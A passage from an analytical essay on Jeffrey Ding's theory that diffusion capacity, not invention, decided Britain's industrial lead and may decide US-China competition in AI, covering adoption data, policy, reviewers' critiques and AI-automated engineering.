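These results come from a model that leaves out unpatented improvements, where ordinary mechanics probably contributed most. They support Ding's theory less than one might expect from Britain's large advantage in learning costs, but they don't refute it.

### War, free markets and the Dutch

Ding considers two other explanations. One is that war pushed Britain to adopt new technology. The government took 17% of Britain's iron output in 1805, and the extra production led to improvements in iron railways, ships and steam engines. Ding replies that war also took workers away from industry, held back building and cut off exports. France was fighting the same war, so any stimulus should have helped both countries.

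That last reply is too hasty, because the same war can affect two economies differently. Ding's footnotes cite evidence that wartime duties protected British ironmasters from Russian and Swedish competition, while the war sheltered French cotton spinners from British competition. If iron machinery was the decisive technology, Britain got the more useful protection. Mokyr has a better objection to the idea that military demand set Britain apart, which is that Continental countries had navies too, and their armies were much larger.

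The other explanation is that Britain's free markets made it better at radical innovation. Ding answers that Britain lacked many features of a modern liberal economy until late in the nineteenth century, and that a talent for radical innovation would not explain why machines spread. He adds that the Netherlands also had an open economy but failed to spread the new technology.

The Netherlands should be just as important a test of Ding's explanation, since it was the leader Britain overtook. But the thesis compares British skills almost entirely with French ones, and a footnote refers readers to an essay by Mokyr for the Dutch case. General education doesn't seem to explain the difference between Britain and the Netherlands, because Allen finds that Britain was not ahead in literacy or numeracy. Coal was also not much more expensive in Amsterdam than in London, though it cost far more in both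 cities than in Newcastle.

Some evidence suggests that the Dutch lacked mechanics. Mokyr reports that English engineers were crucial to the small modern part of Dutch industry, and that Thomas Ainsworth, from a Lancashire textile family, founded the textile industry of Overijssel in the 1830s. But neither the county study nor the patent model covers the Netherlands, so there is much less evidence that skill separated Britain from the Netherlands than from France.

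## What does Britain's case imply for the United States and China in AI?

Ding told ECIPE that he began studying past industrial revolutions to see what they could teach about competition over artificial intelligence. His argument runs in four steps:

1. AI is a general-purpose technology.
2. Such a technology shifts economic power by raising productivity in many industries, which takes decades.
3. No country can keep the underlying inventions to itself for that long.
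4. The lasting advantage therefore goes to the country with the greater diffusion capacity, which depends mainly on how many people can put the technology to work.

If Ding is right, how well small businesses in Iowa and Qinghai use AI matters more than whether an American or a Chinese laboratory has the best model.

In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, Ding supports the first step by pointing to deep learning, the method behind today's AI, in which a program learns patterns from large amounts of data. Deep learning keeps improving and has uses in fields as different as medicine and transport. He also cites Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis, who studied job advertisements and found machine learning more likely to be a general-purpose technology than 3D printing, nanotechnology or blockchain.

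Ding dates the technology to 2012, when a deep-learning program called AlexNet beat older methods in an image-recognition contest. If AI took as long as electricity did, about four decades, its main effect would come in the 2050s. Ding thinks such delays have shortened a little, but he told ECIPE in 2025 that he did not expect a huge effect on productivity before 2030, even in the country that adopts AI first.

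### Why Ding favours the United States

Ding judges in his book that the United States is at present "better positioned to develop the skill infrastructure suitable for AI" (quoted in Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025, *Jeffrey Ding’s Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*). In *The Innovation Fallacy* (2024), an essay adapted from the book, he bases this partly on the number of universities that employ at least one researcher who has published at a leading AI conference, which he uses as a rough sign that a university can train AI engineers. The United States had 159 such universities and China had 29.

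His other indicators concern older digital technology and the links between universities and business. China ranked 83rd on an index of access to information technology, 67 places behind the United States. In 2018, more than 85% of American firms used cloud computing, over twice the Chinese rate. Firms usually reach AI models through the cloud, so Ding expects those without it to adopt AI late. Between 2015 and 2019, American researchers also published more than twice as many AI papers with both university and company authors as Chinese researchers did.

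Most of the indicators with dates predate the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. The university count fits Ding's theory poorly because it identifies places that do research, while the theory is about ordinary engineers. It also counts institutions, not graduates. England had two universities when its machine-makers were pulling ahead, so a similar count in 1820 would have missed its mechanics.

Ding's recommendations follow from the theory. He wants the United States to:

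- give community colleges more support to train people who can work with AI;
- carry out in full the training programmes in the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law on chip-making and research;
- invest in centres that test new technology for businesses, and in the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, whose specialists help firms adopt it.

Ding thinks American policymakers worry too much about keeping inventions from China by refusing visas to graduate students and restricting exports of advanced chips. He believes that no country could monopolize the basic inventions of earlier industrial revolutions, and that the United States therefore can't cut China off from AI.

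Ding's argument is stronger against the visa refusals than against the chip controls. A French workshop that had copied a British machine could use it without British permission, but a firm needs computing power every time it uses AI. Ding told Wang (2025), in *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology*, that many Chinese companies want American-designed Nvidia chips to run AI models as well as to train them. A chip shortage could therefore slow the spread of AI through China's economy, even if Chinese laboratories match every American invention.

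### Has his judgement changed?

Ding has held this view since before the book appeared. In his testimony to a Senate committee, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, Ding (2023) called China "far from being a science and technology superpower". In April 2025 he told Wang that the United States was still better positioned, but that it was too early to know how well China would adopt AI at scale. He sounded more confident in a 2026 interview with the Swiss bank UBS. He said the United States had "a much larger margin to fail" and it would be "very surprising" if China took the lead.

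Ding has become more critical of American policy. In RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025), he wrote that the country was training for a sprint to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as capable as people in all areas, when it should prepare for a marathon of adoption. A few months later, in the South China Morning Post's *China vs. USA* (2026), he said the Trump administration had done "much more damage" than good to the country's ability to spread AI.

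Ding told UBS that in the computer age the United States could hire software engineers from all over the world, while Japan relied mostly on its own. The United States is now damaging that advantage by restricting international students and cutting support for universities and community colleges, which train the engineers his theory depends on. Ding hasn't said how much of the advantage the country could lose before he would change his forecast.

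### Which country is adopting AI faster?

The most direct comparison favours the United States. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the think tank CSIS, cites a November 2025 estimate by Microsoft's AI Economy Institute that 26.3% of working-age Americans used AI, compared with 15.4% of working-age Chinese. China had more users, about 150 million to 58 million, because its population is much larger. The share matters more for Ding's theory, which is about how thoroughly a technology spreads through an economy.

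Neither figure shows how people use AI. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe and an engineer who runs a production line with AI both count as users. Ding cites a 2024 Reuters Institute survey in which only 7% of Americans used ChatGPT every day, and many respondents across the six countries surveyed had tried such tools only once or twice.

Electricity shows why the difference matters. Many factories at first used electric motors to drive whole groups of machines, as their steam engines had done. A survey would have counted them as users of electricity, but the large gains came from redesigning the plant, which they had not yet done.

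Business surveys have the same weakness. Ding told UBS that a finding that 90% of firms in an industry are "using AI" is close to meaningless, because firms interpret the question differently and exaggerate. He would rather track job advertisements for AI engineers and how many tokens each industry pays for. Tokens are the small units of text that a model reads and produces, and they are an imperfect measure too, since firms can waste them.

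The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) says China has rapidly put AI into factories, ports, power grids and hospitals, and "may already be years ahead" in deployment. It agrees with Ding that deployment matters more than having the best model, but reaches the opposite conclusion about who is winning. A research summary published by Harvard likewise says China prioritizes using AI in the physical economy, while American companies concentrate on office work and the pursuit of AGI.

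Ding is sceptical of such examples. He told ECIPE that some Chinese hospitals had announced they were using DeepSeek, a Chinese model, purely for publicity. In the Hoover Institution's *The US-China AI Race* (2026), recorded in October, the economist Martin Chorzempa also explains why China may not be as far ahead in adoption as many assume.

The two sides may be looking at different firms. A modern port can run on AI while thousands of small suppliers still keep their records on paper. Ding's evidence is mostly about smaller firms. In 2020, fewer than a tenth of China's small and medium-sized businesses had started projects to improve their operations with data-based predictions. He adds that Chinese companies are less willing to pay for AI subscriptions. That is weaker evidence of low adoption than it sounds, because Chinese laboratories give away many of their models, which firms can download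 and use without a subscription.

Chinese policy has also moved towards diffusion, so Ding can no longer argue that China's leaders are neglecting it. In 2024 he could cite a national plan to make China the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. In August 2025, however, China's State Council published its "AI Plus" guidelines, which aim for new AI devices, AI agents and similar applications to reach a penetration rate above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. China could meet these targets and still have the shallow adoption that Ding describes, because a firm can install a device without changing its own working practices.

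American policy has moved in the same direction. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan identifies slow adoption, more than a lack of advanced models, as the main obstacle. Ding welcomes this, but he told the South China Morning Post that it was like treating a sprained ankle "while the patient is bleeding out".

The available figures suggest that the United States has a modest lead in individual use of AI. They don't show which country has more firms that have reorganized their work around AI, and under Ding's theory, that will decide the contest.

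### What did his reviewers object to?

In October 2025 the journal *Asia Policy* published a roundtable on the book, with four reviews and a reply from Ding. The political scientist Daniel Drezner found the history persuasive but doubted that it could guide policy. He argued that people can be sure something is a general-purpose technology only after it has transformed the economy. If green energy turned out to matter more than AI, a country might have built the wrong institutions.

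Ding replied that researchers can spot likely candidates early. Sergio Petralia, for example, looks at patents that use a technology's vocabulary and counts how many different fields they belong to. The count can show that a technology is spreading among inventors, though not that it will make firms more productive. AI already has uses in many kinds of work, so the size and timing of its gains are now more in doubt than their breadth.

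Drezner also complained that the theory leaves out politics. New technology creates losers who may resist it, and few politicians plan decades ahead. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen similarly pointed to "firewalls", political barriers that stop a technology from spreading, such as American efforts to block renewable energy.

Ding accepted much of this. He wrote that broad adoption helps many people a little, so it has weaker lobbies than a policy that favours one industry. He suggested that decentralized systems might adjust their training faster, but left the question to later research. On planning ahead, he thought leaders could at least avoid harmful steps, such as turning away Chinese students, and were responsible for putting his findings into practice.

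That is a reasonable division of labour for a scholar, but it leaves the forecast incomplete. Ding's complaints about visas and college funding are about political choices. His theory explains why such choices would weaken the United States, but not why a country with so much to lose would make them or how long they might last.

David Kang questioned the comparison with Japan, which Ding uses as an example of a challenger that led in important industries but failed to spread computers widely. Kang thought Japan had simply been too small to overtake the United States. China has four times the American population, so it could match the size of the American economy with a quarter of the income per head. Kang also noted that Ding himself reports that 78% of China's growth between 1978 and 2007 came from total factor productivity, which suggests that China is good at becoming more efficient.

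Ding answered that power depends on both the size of an economy and its efficiency, and that a large population is also expensive to support. By his figures, Japan's total output peaked at 71% of the American level and its income per head at around 85%, while China's total output is now around 65%. His reply answers the claim that a quarter of American efficiency would be enough, but not the point about productivity growth. His 2024 essay answers that point in part, citing an estimate that China's productivity growth fell from 2.8% a year in the decade before the 2008 financial crisis to 0.7% in the decade after it.

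The historian Victor Seow asked who decides that a technology has spread successfully, and by what measure. Systems that look impressive from a distance often work unevenly and need constant upkeep. Ding grouped this question with Drezner's but did not say how to measure whether a technology has spread. His later advice to UBS about job advertisements and tokens comes closer to an answer.

Wei and Solingen wanted a way to tell in advance which training systems work, rather than calling a system good because the technology spread. Ding conceded that he had not specified this. He wrote that the institutions changed from evening lectures in mechanics' institutes to computer science degrees, and only their function stayed the same. Wei and Solingen also asked whether AI might be unlike any earlier technology, because it replaces workers quickly and could drive its own diffusion. Ding did not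 discuss that question in his reply.

### What if AI can do the engineering?

An iron lathe was useless until a mechanic set it up, and mechanics took years to train. AI systems can now do some of the equivalent setup work themselves. Ding told UBS that when he assesses a country's skills, he looks for developers who can take a freely available model, adjust it with one industry's data and build a trial version for a particular company. That is largely software work, and as of late 2026 AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

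This could undermine the last step of Ding's argument. China's labour ministry has reported a shortage of five million AI workers, which he counts as a barrier to diffusion. If software can do much of their work, a country could close such a gap by running more copies of it. The number of universities would then matter less, and the supply of chips and electricity would matter more.

The delay could shrink too. General-purpose technologies spread slowly partly because each industry has to invent its own ways of using them. AI systems that can write software, run tests and redesign a process could speed up both those inventions and the spread of the original technology.

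Ding assumes that rivals soon catch up with an invention, which may not hold for AI. If the best models help to build better ones, the leading laboratory could improve faster than others can copy it. *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay republished by Kritik Bakis in 2026, notes that experts disagree about whether rivals will quickly imitate each advance or find it ever slower and costlier to catch up. In the second case, the country with the best model might also be best able to spread AI, and Ding's distinction between inventing a technology and spreading it would lose much of its value.

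Forecasters differ widely on how soon this could happen. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026 that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless governments or companies deliberately slowed AI development. Its main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up one laboratory's research. In a debate hosted by podcaster Dwarkesh Patel the same month, researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI would improve itself explosively and surpass every human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

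*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, suggests that AI models' skill at engineering does not yet guarantee skill at research. Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, one model achieved 15% of the human method's gain and another achieved 2%. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method. For Ding's theory, however, engineering may matter more than research, because most firms need someone to fit existing AI to their business and few need a new way to train it.

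Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. A country a year behind the frontier can therefore use last year's best AI abilities very cheaply. This supports Ding's case, because it makes it harder to profit from being first. But falling prices also weaken his case, because cheap AI can spread much faster than electricity, which needed new power stations and wiring.

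### What could still slow adoption?

Firms would still have to reorganize. Ding cites a Chinese media report that companies had trouble using large models because the models did badly at specialized industrial tasks, adapting them cost a lot, and buyers could not tell which was best. Better AI should ease all three problems, but it can't by itself make a manager close a department or persuade staff to share what they know, and the businesses with most to lose may fight the change. Globalization has not removed this difficulty either. Ding told ECIPE about a 2015 study by Andrews, Criscuolo and Gal, who found that new technology was reaching leading firms in different countries faster than before, while the gap between those firms and the rest of their own economies had grown.

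Regulation could slow China in particular. Its draft rules of April 2023 required developers to verify the truth of their training data, which is almost impossible when the data comes from across the internet. The government later relaxed some provisions, but Ding thinks political censorship is still poorly suited to systems that can write about anything. Rules on where companies may store data had already made it harder for small Chinese firms to use foreign cloud services.

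Energy limits every country that wants to replace scarce engineers with AI, because more AI workers need more data centres and power. Chinese laboratories also invest far less in computing than American ones, which Ding attributes to restricted access to chips, less money and weaker demand from businesses.

Since finishing the book, Ding has become more interested in accidents. Safety fears held back nuclear power for years, and he thinks a single serious AI failure could similarly damage public trust. He told ECIPE that careful regulation might help a country over the long run, even if it slowed adoption at first. More capable AI does not remove this risk, and a country may increase it by giving AI engineering work before it can check the results.
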